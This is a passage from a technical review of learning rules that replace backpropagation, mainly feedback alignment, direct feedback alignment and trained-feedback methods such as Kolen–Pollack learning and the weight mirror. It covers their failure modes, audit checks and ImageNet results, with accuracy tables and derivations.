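Launay and colleagues suspected in 2019 that a convolutional layer, which reuses the same filters at every position, has too few adjustable weights to both learn the task and align with random feedback. Very narrow fully connected layers have the same problem. Bartunov and colleagues found that DFA performed poorly on MNIST with layers of 256 neurons.

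Refinetti and colleagues make the argument precise for DFA. In a linear network that starts at zero, every weight matrix between two hidden layers takes the form

Wₗ = Bₗ Sₗ Bₗ₋₁ᵀ

where Sₗ is a square matrix with one row per output, like the matrix S in the network with one hidden layer. If Sₗ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, Wₗ is proportional to Bₗ Bₗ₋₁ᵀ. Backpropagation's signal to layer l then contains the product BₗBₗ₊₁ᵀBₗ₊₁e. In a wide layer, Bₗ₊₁ᵀBₗ₊₁ is itself close to a multiple of the identity, so this reduces to Bₗe, which is what DFA sends.

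A convolutional layer's weight matrix has zeros wherever two neurons are too far apart to connect, and the same few numbers repeat everywhere else. The product of two random matrices has neither property, so a convolutional layer can't take this form.

A convolutional layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 × 3 filters, applied to a 32 × 32 image, has 36,864 adjustable weights. Written out as a full matrix, it has about 4.3 billion entries, and more than 99% of them have to be zero. If the two feedback matrices are independent, the best possible filters give a matrix at an angle of about 89.8° to the one DFA would need. Even without weight sharing, the zeros alone would keep the angle at about 85°.

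The argument explains DFA's results better than FA's. In a convolutional network, FA usually sends the error back through random filters of the same shape as the forward ones, so the structure doesn't prevent the two from matching. To test whether such a match would reduce accuracy, Moskovitz and colleagues trained their nine-layer network by backpropagation with a penalty that pulled each layer's weights towards a fixed random target. The weights became about as aligned with their targets as FA's do with their feedback, and accuracy on ImageNet was 54.1%, against 54.5% without the penalty. The filters could therefore align partly with random weights and still learn the task.

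Weight sharing is probably part of the reason DFA does badly in convolutional networks, but it can't explain every failure of fixed random feedback. FA also failed on ImageNet in Bartunov and colleagues' network, which had no weight sharing.

### Updates that use few directions

Boeshertz and colleagues propose that random feedback confines learning to a few directions in weight space, and that alignment stops growing as a result. They trained convolutional networks with one to four layers on CIFAR-10, with 64 channels and 3 × 3 filters in each layer. They tuned every method separately at every depth. FA and DFA became less accurate as they added layers. In the four-layer network, the cosine between FA's updates and backpropagation's rose early in training, then leveled off.

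To count the directions in a matrix of updates, they use the effective rank. The singular values σᵢ of a matrix measure its strength along a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each by their sum gives the shares

pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ

and the effective rank is

exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

If a matrix's four singular values are equal, its effective rank is 4. If they are 10, 1, 1 and 1, its ordinary rank is still 4, but its effective rank is about 2.2 because most of the matrix's strength lies along one direction.

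They applied this measure to the updates in two ways. First, they measured the effective rank of a single layer's gradient at a given step ("gradient" here includes FA and DFA updates, which are not true gradients). In the four-layer network, FA's effective rank was 12% lower than backpropagation's in the first layer and 76% lower in the last. DFA's was 25% lower in the first layer and 83% lower in the last. The collapse appears only in deeper networks. In networks with one or two layers, the first layer's gradients had a higher effective rank with random feedback than with backpropagation.

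The other was the effective rank of the path that training takes. They collected 100 gradients of the last convolutional layer, scaled each to length 1, and computed the cosine between every pair. The resulting 100 × 100 matrix has an effective rank of 1 if all the gradients point the same way and 100 if they are all perpendicular. The effective rank was close to 100 with backpropagation, while with FA it stayed below 20 and ended at 12. It would be 12 if every pair of gradients had a cosine of 0.6, an angle of 53°. The network's features, meaning the activity that reaches the classifier, also had a much lower effective rank with random feedback than with backpropagation.

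Fixed random feedback can be expected to give layers less varied error signals. Backpropagation's feedback changes as the forward weights change, which varies its gradients, while the feedback in feedback alignment (FA) is constant. In deep linear networks, FA can also square the relative strengths of the signal's directions from one layer to the next, so weak directions fade quickly. Under direct feedback alignment (DFA), the signals sent to a layer, before they are multiplied by the activation function's slope, can't span more directions than the network has outputs, which is ten on CIFAR-10.

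But a low effective rank could be a result of the failure as well as its cause. A network that is not learning keeps making the same errors, so its updates will resemble one another whatever the reason for the failure. Experiments that changed the rank and measured the effect on accuracy provide better evidence.

### Raising the effective rank

Muon is an optimiser, a procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. Like many optimisers, it keeps a running average of recent gradients. It factors this average into UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold the directions and Σ the singular values, and changes the weights in proportion to UVᵀ. This gives every direction the same strength, so the effective rank of the matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 would rise from 2.2 to 4.

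Replacing AdamW, a standard optimiser, with Muon raised FA's accuracy in the four-layer network from 58.3% to 69.8%. It also raised the gradients' effective rank and their agreement with backpropagation's gradients in every layer. Backpropagation gained much less. Boeshertz and colleagues plot its accuracy on this network but don't give the figure.

Muon differs from AdamW in more than rank, so they ran several controls:

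- **Fewer directions.** They limited Muon to the strongest 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of directions and kept the overall size of the update the same. FA and DFA lost much of their accuracy when only a small share of directions remained, especially in deeper networks. Backpropagation lost less.
- **Added noise.** They added random noise to AdamW's updates, with a size of 0.1 or 1 times that of the update. This raises the effective rank, but it did not reproduce Muon's gains.
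- **Low-rank updates.** Keeping only the two or five strongest directions, with their original strengths, was catastrophic for FA and made little difference to backpropagation.
- **Intermediate optimisers.** They used a family of optimisers that runs from ordinary gradient descent with momentum to Muon. FA's accuracy improved as the strengths of the directions became more equal.

The noise control is the most informative of these because it shows that moving in more directions does not help by itself. FA's updates already contain the useful directions, but these are too weak to have much effect until Muon strengthens them.

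Batch normalisation had a similar effect. In the four-layer network it raised the effective rank of FA's last-layer gradients by 196% and DFA's by 249%, and accuracy no longer fell much with depth. Liao and colleagues had already found that batch normalisation helped FA, but did not explain why. A high rank is not good in itself, though, since batch normalisation lowered the effective rank of backpropagation's path by 18 to 31%.

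Launay and colleagues reported the opposite in 2019, finding that batch normalisation led to a catastrophic loss of accuracy in convolutional networks trained with DFA. They cautioned that it was hard to draw a conclusion because DFA was not really training the convolutional layers in those networks. The two studies differ in several details, and neither explains the disagreement.

### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

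Boeshertz and colleagues then trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 on larger datasets. On ImageNet, the share of images classified correctly was:

| Network and rule | AdamW | With batch normalisation | With Muon | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, backpropagation | 53.0% | 53.1% | 53.2% | 56.6% |
| AlexNet, FA | 0.1% | 11.3% | 11.7% | 20.2% |
| AlexNet, DFA | 0.2% | 16.1% | 18.9% | 26.2% |
| ResNet-18, backpropagation | 60.3% | 67.1% | 65.9% | 68.2% |
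| ResNet-18, FA | diverged | 19.0% | 6.6% | 27.4% |
| ResNet-18, DFA | diverged | 14.9% | 2.1% | 17.6% |

FA alone did no better than chance (0.1%) in AlexNet. Batch normalisation raised its accuracy to 11.3%, and adding Muon raised it to 20.2%, still 36 points behind backpropagation with the same additions. Sign-concordant feedback trails backpropagation by about five points on ResNet-18.

The size of the remaining gap suggests that rank collapse is one of several causes. Muon's gains are also not always specific to random feedback. On STL-10, which has few labelled images, Muon raised AlexNet's accuracy from 49.0% to 70.8% with FA and from 71.1% to 85.2% with backpropagation. The evidence that Muon especially helps random feedback is stronger on ImageNet, where Muon alone did almost nothing for backpropagation in AlexNet.

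In the four-layer convolutional network, Muon and batch normalisation both increased the agreement between DFA's updates and backpropagation's. Because convolutional layers share weights, this also weakens the claim that weight sharing makes alignment impossible.

None of this makes FA a better model of the brain. Muon depends on the singular values of a layer's whole update matrix, which no single synapse could have access to, and Boeshertz and colleagues present it as a way to investigate FA, not as a theory of plasticity. Batch normalisation uses statistics from many examples at once. Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activity separately for each example, is closer to something neurons might do, and it helped FA in all six combinations of network and dataset they tried. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised AlexNet's accuracy from 9.2% to 29.4% with FA and from 38.2% to 47.8% with backpropagation.

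## How to check whether the hidden layers learned anything

Researchers usually judge whether a rule with random feedback works by the network's test accuracy and the average cosine between the rule's teaching signals and backpropagation's. *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss* (Yuren Hao, Xiang Wan and ChengXiang Zhai, 2026) showed that both can look good when the hidden layers have learned nothing useful.

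They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10. A linear layer, the embedding, turns each image into a list of numbers h. A series of blocks then adds to this list, so that block l changes it from h to h + f(h), where f is the block's output. A final layer normalisation rescales the list and a linear classifier reads it. For comparison, they trained the same network with every block frozen at its random starting values, so that only the embedding, the normalisation and the classifier learned. This frozen-blocks baseline shows how well the network does without any learning in its hidden blocks. The table gives averages over three runs, for networks with two blocks and lists of 512 numbers:

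| Method | Test accuracy | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 60.7% | about 1 |
| Frozen-blocks baseline | 34.9% | – |
| Feedback alignment | 34.5% | 0.48 |
| Direct feedback alignment | 29.7% | 0.19 |

The blocks that FA trained added nothing to the network's accuracy, and the blocks that DFA trained lowered it by five points. FA's accuracy is above the 10% expected by chance, so without the second row it would look as if the network had learned something from partly aligned feedback.

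Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the blocks learned anything, because the embedding and the classifier can learn regardless of what the blocks do, much as the output weights alone can fit the data in a very wide network. Frozen random blocks barely change their input. In a four-block network, the cosine between the vector entering them and the vector leaving them is 0.98, so the baseline is close to a linear classifier on raw pixels, which a trained network should easily beat.

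### When the true gradient disappears

The cosine can fail in two ways. The first arises because each block minimises −f·a under FA and DFA, where f is the block's output and a is its teaching signal. This objective doesn't limit the length of f, so if f already points along a, doubling its length makes −f·a twice as negative.

The growth doesn't affect the classifier, because the final normalisation rescales h to a standard size whatever its length. The loss therefore doesn't depend on the length of the final h, so backpropagation's signal there has no component along h. Random feedback can have one. The growth also accumulates across blocks, because each block adds to a running total. In a four-block network trained by DFA, the final h had a length of about 10⁸ after 100 passes through the data.

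When h is that long, changing it by an ordinary amount barely affects its normalised value. The true gradient at the last layer therefore shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of h. It fell from about 10⁻³ at the start of training to about 10⁻⁹ at the end.

PyTorch, the software that computed the cosines, sets a minimum of 10⁻⁸ in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The gradient fell below that minimum within 20 passes. If the minimum replaces the gradient's length, a gradient of length 10⁻⁹ that matched DFA's signal perfectly would score 0.1 instead of 1. Hao and colleagues regard what is left of the gradient as rounding noise, so the cosine no longer compares DFA with backpropagation. Scaling the gradient up first would avoid the minimum, but it couldn't restore what rounding had already destroyed.

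The collapse of the gradient depends on the final normalisation, but the blocks' growth doesn't. When Hao and colleagues removed that normalisation, h still grew to about 10⁷ under random feedback, but the gradient stayed above 10⁻⁴ and the cosine remained a valid measurement. In a small vision Transformer with a final normalisation, the gradient collapsed under both FA and DFA, while in the four-block network it collapsed only under DFA.

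### When one layer carries the average

The second failure can happen even when every gradient can be measured. Hao and colleagues trained networks of different depths and recorded the cosine at the lowest layer separately from the rest. Each row below comes from a single run. The third column can be calculated from their figures by multiplying the average cosine over the other layers by the number of those layers.

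| Blocks | FA, lowest layer | FA, sum over the others | DFA, lowest layer | DFA, average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.40 | −0.005 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.000 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.000 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.000 |
| 12 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.000 |

Under FA the sum stays between 0.8 and 1 however many layers there are, as we would expect if one layer had a cosine near 1 and the others had cosines near zero. In the four-block network, the top block's cosine was 0.995. That block sits next to the output, where the gradient is exact, so its signal has passed through almost no random feedback, and we can learn almost nothing from its cosine about whether random feedback works.

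DFA has the opposite pattern, in which the lowest layer aligns fairly well and the layers above it don't align at all. This resembles the first stage of the bottom-up alignment that Refinetti and colleagues observed, without the later stages.

The averages in the first table are therefore about what you would get if only one of the two layers were aligned. For FA, 0.03 and 0.96 average to about 0.5, and for DFA, 0.40 and zero average to 0.2.

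A gradient too small to measure and a cosine near zero are separate failures. After one pass through the data, DFA's upper layers had cosines between −0.04 and 0.02, although the gradient was still large enough to measure. Hao and colleagues then added a penalty on the squared length of each block's output. A weak penalty kept h about 20,000 times shorter and made the gradient measurable again, but the cosine in the upper layers stayed at zero. A penalty 100 times stronger raised it to 0.15. When they replaced the feedback matrices of one such network with new random ones, the cosine fell back to zero, so the forward weights had adapted to the particular matrices used in training. The stronger penalty also lowered backpropagation's accuracy by about five points.

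They also trained only the top blocks and left the lower ones frozen, which shows where the accuracy comes from. In the two-block network:

| Blocks trained | Backpropagation | FA | DFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6% | 35.9% | 34.9% |
| Top block only | 58.3% | 41.2% | 22.6% |
| Both | 60.3% | 36.1% | 30.2% |

FA gained five points from the top block, which receives a nearly exact gradient, and lost them when the block below it learned from random feedback. The average cosine of 0.48 doesn't show this.

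### A valid cosine can still mislead

Reporting the cosine for each layer and checking that the gradient is large enough would fix both problems, but ranking methods by cosine would still be a mistake. To test this, Hao and colleagues built two more teaching signals. State Bridge trains a small network at each layer to predict the final h, passes the prediction through the real classifier, and uses the gradient of the resulting loss. Credit Bridge trains a small network to estimate a single value from the layer's activity and uses the slope of that estimate. The researchers trained all four methods with the strong penalty, so every cosine was valid. The last column gives the fall in test loss after one small step along each method's teaching signals.

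| Method | Test accuracy | Cosine in the upper layers | Fall in test loss (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Bridge | 45.3% | 0.32 | 19.3 |
| FA | 36.9% | 0.42 | 2.1 |
| Credit Bridge | 36.0% | 0.68 | 4.3 |
| DFA | 36.0% | 0.15 | 0.5 |

Credit Bridge had the best cosine but only matched DFA's accuracy. State Bridge had a lower cosine than FA but was eight points more accurate. The evidence that cosine can rank methods wrongly comes mostly from State Bridge, because the other three methods are within a point of each other in accuracy, and the last column puts them in the same order as the cosine does. Four methods on one architecture are enough to show that the cosine ranking can be wrong, but not how often.

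Such cases are to be expected, since the cosine describes only a single step. The updates of FA and backpropagation both vanish where the output error is zero. In *Random Feedback Alignment Algorithms to train Neural Networks*, Chu and Bacho (2023) showed that, to first order, FA stays near such a point only if its updates nearby make an angle below 90° with backpropagation's. Alignment is therefore necessary for settling at a solution, but they also argue that it doesn't guarantee a good one.

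The clearest experiment trained two networks on the same MNIST images from the same starting weights, one with backpropagation and one with feedback alignment (FA). After 25,000 steps, each network was given the other's weights and training continued. The backpropagation network stayed close to FA's solution. The FA network moved away from backpropagation's solution at once, and its accuracy dropped.

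### Three checks

Hao and colleagues recommend three measurements at the end of training:

1. Scale stability. Divide the length of h after each block by its length before the block, and take the largest ratio. A ratio above 50 is a warning.
2. Reference validity. Measure the length of the true gradient at the last layer. Below 10⁻⁷, ten times PyTorch's floor, the cosine is unreliable.
3. Depth utility. Train the frozen-blocks baseline and subtract its accuracy from the network's. A gain of less than two percentage points is a failure. This check makes sense only if backpropagation itself beats the baseline.

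A run fails if it triggers both the first and second checks, or the third. Growth alone does not count as a failure, because the cosine may still be valid. They also advise computing both signals on the same batch of images, with the network in the same mode, and recording lengths before any rescaling. The table shows the results of the checks for their main cases. Backpropagation passed all three checks in each of these networks.

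| Network and dataset | Rule | Accuracy | Baseline | Largest growth | Gradient length | Checks triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, CIFAR-10 | FA | 40.1% | 34.9% | 13 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | none |
| 4 blocks, CIFAR-10 | DFA | 30.6% | 34.9% | 1,856 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | all three |
| 2 blocks, CIFAR-10 | FA | 34.5% | 34.9% | below 50 | above 10⁻⁷ | depth utility |
| 4 blocks, CIFAR-100 | FA | 13.3% | 17.8% | 16 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | depth utility |
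| 4 blocks, CIFAR-100 | DFA | 8.8% | 17.8% | 1,004 | 9 × 10⁻⁹ | all three |
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 | FA | 16.3% | 57.0% | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | all three |
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 | DFA | 25.6% | 57.0% | 8 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | all three |

The depth-utility check alone catches every failure in Hao and colleagues' table, so their results don't support their claim that each check catches a case the others miss. The first two checks still help in deciding whether to believe a cosine and in seeing what went wrong. If only one check is feasible, training the baseline is the best choice.

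The exact values of the first two thresholds matter little. In the four-block CIFAR-10 network, any growth limit between 17 and 694 gives the same verdicts. The third threshold is more sensitive because its baseline depends on how the embedding learns. The 34.9% figure corresponds to a baseline whose embedding learned from DFA's signals. With a backpropagated embedding, the frozen four-block network reached 38.9%. FA's 40.1% is five points above the first figure but only about one above the second, so using the second baseline would turn FA's only pass into a failure. The lower baseline tests whether FA's blocks add anything to the rest of what FA learned, while the higher one tests whether FA beats the best that frozen blocks allow. The second test is harder and more relevant to anyone choosing a training method.

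### How far the audit reaches

The audit covers small networks. The main residual networks had three runs each on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while the depth comparison and most results on other architectures come from a single run. Hao and colleagues list a small convolutional network among their architectures but give no results for it. They gave two other architectures a "pass" without the depth-utility check, because the baseline was missing or beat backpropagation. One of these passes means very little, because FA reached 29.5% on that network, which has no final normalisation, while backpropagation reached 61.6%.

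All the methods also used the same training settings, including the learning rate. Launay and colleagues found in 2020 that DFA generally needed lower learning rates than backpropagation, so some of the failed runs might have succeeded with careful tuning. The audit is therefore better evidence about the measurements than about how well FA and DFA can perform at their best.

Earlier positive reports can be judged by whether they included a comparison with untrained hidden layers, as Lillicrap and colleagues did. Their 2016 control froze the first layer of a small four-layer network. This is the same kind of test as depth utility, and FA passed it. The network had tanh neurons, whose activity stays between −1 and 1, and no final normalisation, so the first failure could not occur. They had also compared FA with training only the output weights on each of their first three tasks. The audit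 gives no reason to doubt these results, but they concern shallow networks on easy problems and don't show that random feedback trains the middle of a deep residual network.

The 2020 results of Launay and colleagues also hold up fairly well, although they measured the cosine at only one layer and took any positive value as a sign of learning, which the audit shows to be unsafe. For the Deep & Cross recommender, they reported an average cosine of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.91. Because a cosine must lie between −1 and 1, a spread that wide means the signal pointed in almost exactly the right direction on about 70% of the examples and almost exactly the opposite direction on the rest. Like an average over layers, an average over examples can hide such differences.

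"Direct Feedback Alignment Scales to Modern Deep Learning Tasks and Architectures" also reports results for networks in which only the top layer learned. The Transformer trained this way had a perplexity of 428, compared with 52 to 182 with DFA and about 30 with backpropagation. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. A graph network on the Cora citation dataset scored 37.0% with only its top layer trained and 79.9% with DFA. These gains are large, but the Transformer baseline is easier to beat than one that freezes only the blocks, because its embeddings stayed random too. Some of the Transformer's improvement with DFA may come from its embeddings, which were trained by backpropagation through the first block.

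In 2019, Launay and colleagues reported layer-by-layer cosines for a convolutional network trained by DFA on CIFAR-10. The cosines were 0.02, 0.15 and 0.59 in the three convolutional layers and 1.0 in the classifier, which learns from the true gradient. They averaged 0.44, and the network reached 62.7% accuracy. Launay and colleagues credited most of that accuracy to the classifier, so they did not consider the result a success.

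Many newer methods are judged by how far they improve on DFA, but the audit shows that a method can beat DFA without its hidden layers learning anything. In the vision Transformer above, leaving the blocks untrained would have improved on DFA by 31 points. Lin and colleagues compared their nonlinear feedback with backpropagation, DFA and three relatives of DFA, but not with a frozen network. Their gains over DFA are large, and a frozen baseline would show how much of them comes from hidden layers that learn and how much from hidden layers that do less damage.

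*Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* reweights the directions in DFA's updates. This method beat plain DFA by wide margins on artificial tasks, but some of the gain came from stability alone, because plain DFA's training loss had blown up in nearly all the difficult runs. As a control, the paper also compared the two methods with updates of the same length. The new method still did better in the difficult cases, which is better evidence that its directions were useful. On Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) with some wrong labels, however, correcting only the length of DFA's updates worked slightly better than the new method.

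## Feedback weights that are trained

Feedback alignment trains only the forward weights and keeps the feedback weights B fixed. A network can also train B. If B becomes equal to the transposed forward weights, the teaching signals match those of backpropagation. The difficulty is getting information about the forward weights into B without copying them.

### Kolen–Pollack learning

John Kolen and Jordan Pollack pointed out in 1994 that two synapses don't need to exchange their strengths if they always change by the same amount. Take the network with one hidden layer again. The output weights W change by η e hᵀ on each example. Let the feedback weights make the same change, transposed, and let both sets lose a small share λ of their value at every step:

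ΔW = η e hᵀ − λW

ΔBᵀ = η e hᵀ − λBᵀ

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the learning terms, so each step multiplies W − Bᵀ by 1 − λ, whatever the data and errors are. With λ = 0.001, the difference falls by about two thirds in 1,000 steps (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37) and by more than 99% in 5,000, about one pass through ImageNet in batches of 256 images.

Without weight decay, the difference between W and Bᵀ would never shrink. The angle between them could still fall, because both receive the same updates, but it would hardly fall in a very wide network, where the weights barely move.

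The 1994 design sent weight changes from one synapse to the other, which is no easier for a brain than sending the weights. *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (Akrout, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) removed this step. The change η eₖhⱼ depends on two signals, eₖ and hⱼ. The forward synapse from hidden neuron j to output k already has both, since it receives hⱼ as its input and eₖ as its teaching signal. The feedback synapse from k to j receives eₖ as its input but lacks hⱼ, so Akrout and colleagues added connections that carry each hidden neuron's activity to the neuron that handles its feedback. Each synapse can then compute its own change, which makes the rule local.

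This method requires a one-to-one pairing between forward and feedback neurons, with the same learning rate and decay rate for both sets of weights. If the feedback weights learn twice as fast but decay equally, B settles at 2Wᵀ. The signal then has the right direction, but each layer doubles its size, so it is about 1,000 times too large after ten layers. If the decay rates differ, the forward and feedback weights average past changes over different lengths of time, and even the direction is slightly off. A large λ makes the weights match faster but can hold back learning, and Akrout and colleagues had no proof that a good balance always exists.

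The rule is a non-gradient rule, like feedback alignment, until the feedback weights match the transposed forward weights. It then becomes backpropagation with weight decay, which follows a true gradient.

### The weight mirror

The second method of Akrout and colleagues estimates the forward weights from activity. Suppose two hidden neurons feed one output through the weights 0.8 and 0.6, and both fire at random, each taking the value +1 or −1 independently of the other. The four possible patterns give these outputs:

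| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output | Neuron 1 × output | Neuron 2 × output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The last two columns average 0.8 and 0.6, which are the weights. In general, if the activity x is independent noise with mean zero and variance σ², the average of x(Wx)ᵀ is σ²Wᵀ.

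The network therefore alternates between learning its task and a "mirror" mode. In mirror mode, one layer at a time fires randomly, the feedback neurons copy the activity of their forward partners, and each feedback weight changes by the product of the activities at its two ends. Weight decay keeps B from growing without limit, and B settles near a multiple of Wᵀ.

The estimate is noisy because each output also responds to all its other inputs. If N neurons feed an output and the network tries n noise patterns, the error in each estimated weight is about √(N/n) times the size of a typical weight. With a hundred patterns per incoming connection, the angle between the estimated and true weights is about 6°. Akrout and colleagues saw the dependence on N in their results, where the match was worst in the final layer, whose neurons had the most inputs.

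The weight mirror is local and needs no training data, so it could run during sleep. However, it requires a separate mode and one-to-one pairing of neurons, and it has to run again as W changes. It approximates the true gradient closely but never exactly.

### ImageNet in 2019 and 2020

Akrout and colleagues trained two standard networks on ImageNet. The table gives the share of test images classified correctly:

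| Feedback | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 69.9% | 77.1% |
| Kolen–Pollack | 70.8% | 76.1% |
| Weight mirror | 69.8% | 76.6% |
| Sign-concordant | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Feedback alignment | 2.6% | 1.1% |

Moving batch normalisation elsewhere in the network improved sign-concordant feedback by a point or two but made little difference to the other methods. In ResNet-50, the weight mirror kept the feedback weights within 12° of the forward weights in every layer and the teaching signals within 25° of backpropagation's. Kolen–Pollack learning brought both angles close to zero within 20 passes through the data. These results can be interpreted without a frozen-blocks baseline, because networks with untrained hidden layers score far below 70% on ImageNet.

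Kunin and colleagues tried to repeat the weight mirror result in 2020 and reached only 63.5% with ResNet-18, about six points below the original. They then searched 824 combinations of settings, and the best gave 64.1%. Training other architectures with either the original settings or the new ones failed entirely. The failed reproduction shows how much the result depended on details, though it doesn't prove the original figure wrong.

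To find out why, they wrote these methods in a common form. The forward weights learn from the error that B sends back, while B itself follows the gradient of a separate function, which is a sum of simple terms. For a layer with input activity x and output activity x′, the terms are:

| Term | Formula | Local? |
|---|---|---|
| Decay | ½‖B‖² | yes |
| Amplification | −xᵀBx′ | yes |
| Null | ½‖Bx′‖² | yes |
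| Sparse | ½‖xᵀB‖² | no, because B would have to act on activity at its own output end |
| Self | −trace(BW) | no, because B would have to measure W |

Feedback alignment uses none of the terms, and the weight mirror uses decay and amplification. For the weight mirror, the function has no lowest value, since amplification can make it as negative as one likes. Kunin and colleagues show the consequence with one forward weight w and one feedback weight b that both descend it:

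dw/dt = x²b − λw

db/dt = x²w − λb

The difference w − b always shrinks, at the rate x² + λ, so the two weights align. But their sum w + b grows without limit if x² is larger than λ and decays to zero if x² is smaller. Layers have different activity levels, so no single λ can match x² in all of them. After five passes through ImageNet, the feedback weights in a ResNet-18 were diverging in some layers, collapsing in others and stable in the rest.

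Adding the null term, which also scales with activity, gave a rule they call information alignment. It is still fully local, and its settings transferred better between networks, but it trailed backpropagation, and the gap grew with depth. Two non-local rules did better. Symmetric alignment combines decay with the self term. Activation alignment combines amplification with the sparse term, and for a linear layer its gradient vanishes when B = Wᵀ. Both matched the best results on deep networks and tolerated noisy updates, so Kunin and colleagues suggest that a brain might need only a slow, rough estimate of each forward weight. Guerguiev and colleagues had already proposed a way for spiking neurons to make such an estimate in *Spike-based causal inference for weight alignment* (2019).

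These papers showed that a network can learn ImageNet without copying its forward weights into its feedback weights, but two problems remain. The feedback weights end up nearly equal to the forward weights, which anatomists don't find in the cortex, and the error still has to pass back through the layers one at a time.

### Product feedback alignment

Ji-An and Benna (2024), in *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry*, dealt with the first of these by splitting the feedback path in two. The error first passes through a fixed random matrix B to an extra group of neurons, then through a trained matrix R to the hidden layer, which receives RBe in place of Wᵀe. R follows a local rule of the Kolen–Pollack kind:

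ΔR = η h (Be)ᵀ − λR

Multiplying by B and transposing gives the change in the whole path:

Δ(RB)ᵀ = η (BᵀB) e hᵀ − λ(RB)ᵀ

This is the update of W with an extra factor BᵀB. As the starting values decay, (RB)ᵀ approaches BᵀBW, and the teaching signal approaches WᵀBᵀBe, which equals backpropagation's signal if BᵀB is the identity matrix. No single synapse has to match another, and no two neurons have to connect in both directions.

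For a random B, BᵀB is close to the identity only if the extra group is large. If the group has k times as many neurons as the layer above, the angle between the path and W is about arccos(1/√(1 + 1/k)), which is 45° for k = 1, 18° for k = 10 and 6° for k = 100. Ji-An and Benna used k = 10 and measured about 18° on handwritten digits. With k = 10, BᵀB still weights some directions of the error nearly four times as heavily as others. Making the columns of B perpendicular would remove this distortion, but Ji-An and Benna know of no obvious plasticity rule that would do so.

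With product feedback alignment, ResNet-18 reached 68.5% accuracy on ImageNet with random B and 69.3% with perpendicular columns in B, compared with 69.7% for backpropagation and 64.6% for sign-concordant feedback. On handwritten digits, its accuracy also fell more slowly than that of the other feedback methods as feedback connections were deleted. Product feedback alignment thus comes close to the true gradient with a local rule, but it needs many more neurons, longer training and more memory.

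### Learned direct feedback

Direct feedback alignment lets all layers compute their updates at once, and several groups have tried to keep this advantage while training its matrices. The best fixed matrix for a layer is plausibly the average, over the data, of the rate at which each output changes when each of the layer's neurons changes. (The table of these rates for one input is the layer's Jacobian.)

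Direct Kolen–Pollack learning updates each feedback matrix Bₗ by the product of the layer's activity and the output error, with weight decay. For the last hidden layer this is ordinary Kolen–Pollack learning, and Bₗ converges to the transposed output weights. Lower layers have no forward matrix that connects directly to the output and receives the same updates, so their Bₗ becomes the weights that a direct linear connection to the output would learn from the network's errors. These weights need not resemble the Jacobian. The rule is local and needs little computation, but its results are uneven. In experiments by Lin and colleagues on CIFAR-100, it raised AlexNet's accuracy from 48.0% to 58.0%, close to backpropagation's 61.3%, but lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-32 split into four modules from 27.2% to 21.8%.

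Bacho and Chu (2022), in *Directional Direct Feedback Alignment*, estimate the Jacobian itself. Their method, later published as FDFA, uses forward-mode differentiation, which computes alongside each neuron's activity how fast that activity would change if the network moved slightly in a chosen direction. Every hidden neuron gets a random number v, and the rates of change d pass forward together with the activity:

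dₗ = slope × (Wₗ dₗ₋₁) + vₗ

Each output rate is the sum of the effects of all the random numbers. Multiplying the output rates by one neuron's v and averaging cancels the effects of the other neurons' random numbers and leaves that neuron's column of the Jacobian. Each feedback weight keeps a running average of this product. The weight mirror uses the same principle, but here the noise travels separately from the activity, does not disturb it, and crosses all the layers in one pass.

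Bacho and Chu describe the update as local because it uses only the feedback weight's own value, the neuron's random number and the output's rate of change. However, the network must also carry a second signal forward and broadcast its result to every layer. The method trained small convolutional networks without batch normalisation, where direct Kolen–Pollack learning was unstable, and it clearly outperformed fixed feedback when training AlexNet on CIFAR-100. On that task, it still fell short of backpropagation unless the network started from pretrained weights. Bacho and Chu conclude that feedback close to the average Jacobian isn't enough for deep convolutional networks.

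Caillon, Fagnou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Direct Feedback Learning with Jacobian Alignment Guarantees*, use similar estimates in a method called GrAPE. Instead of averaging them, they turn each feedback matrix a little towards the current estimate, by gradient descent on one minus the cosine between the two. They prove that the expected cosine between a single estimate and the true Jacobian is at least

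√(2/(πn)) × (largest singular value of the Jacobian) / (its overall size)

where n is the number of neurons in the layer. The guarantee is weak. For 512 neurons the bound can't exceed 0.035, which is an angle of 88°, though averaging over a batch improves the estimate. It also concerns the estimate and not the feedback matrix. As Caillon and colleagues note, a matrix can have a positive cosine with the estimate, and the estimate with the Jacobian, while the matrix and the Jacobian point in opposing directions. Two angles of 80° can add up to 160°.

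GrAPE closed 71% of the gap between direct feedback alignment and backpropagation for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it closed 36% of the gap, reaching 38.0% accuracy against 44.2% for backpropagation. It aligns the updates more closely with the gradient and requires roughly one extra forward pass. Caillon and colleagues also trained a 56-layer ResNet and Transformers, but in these larger networks GrAPE is not a purely local method. For very deep networks they add one backpropagation step, on a single small batch, every few passes through the data, and their Transformers use backpropagation inside the attention blocks.

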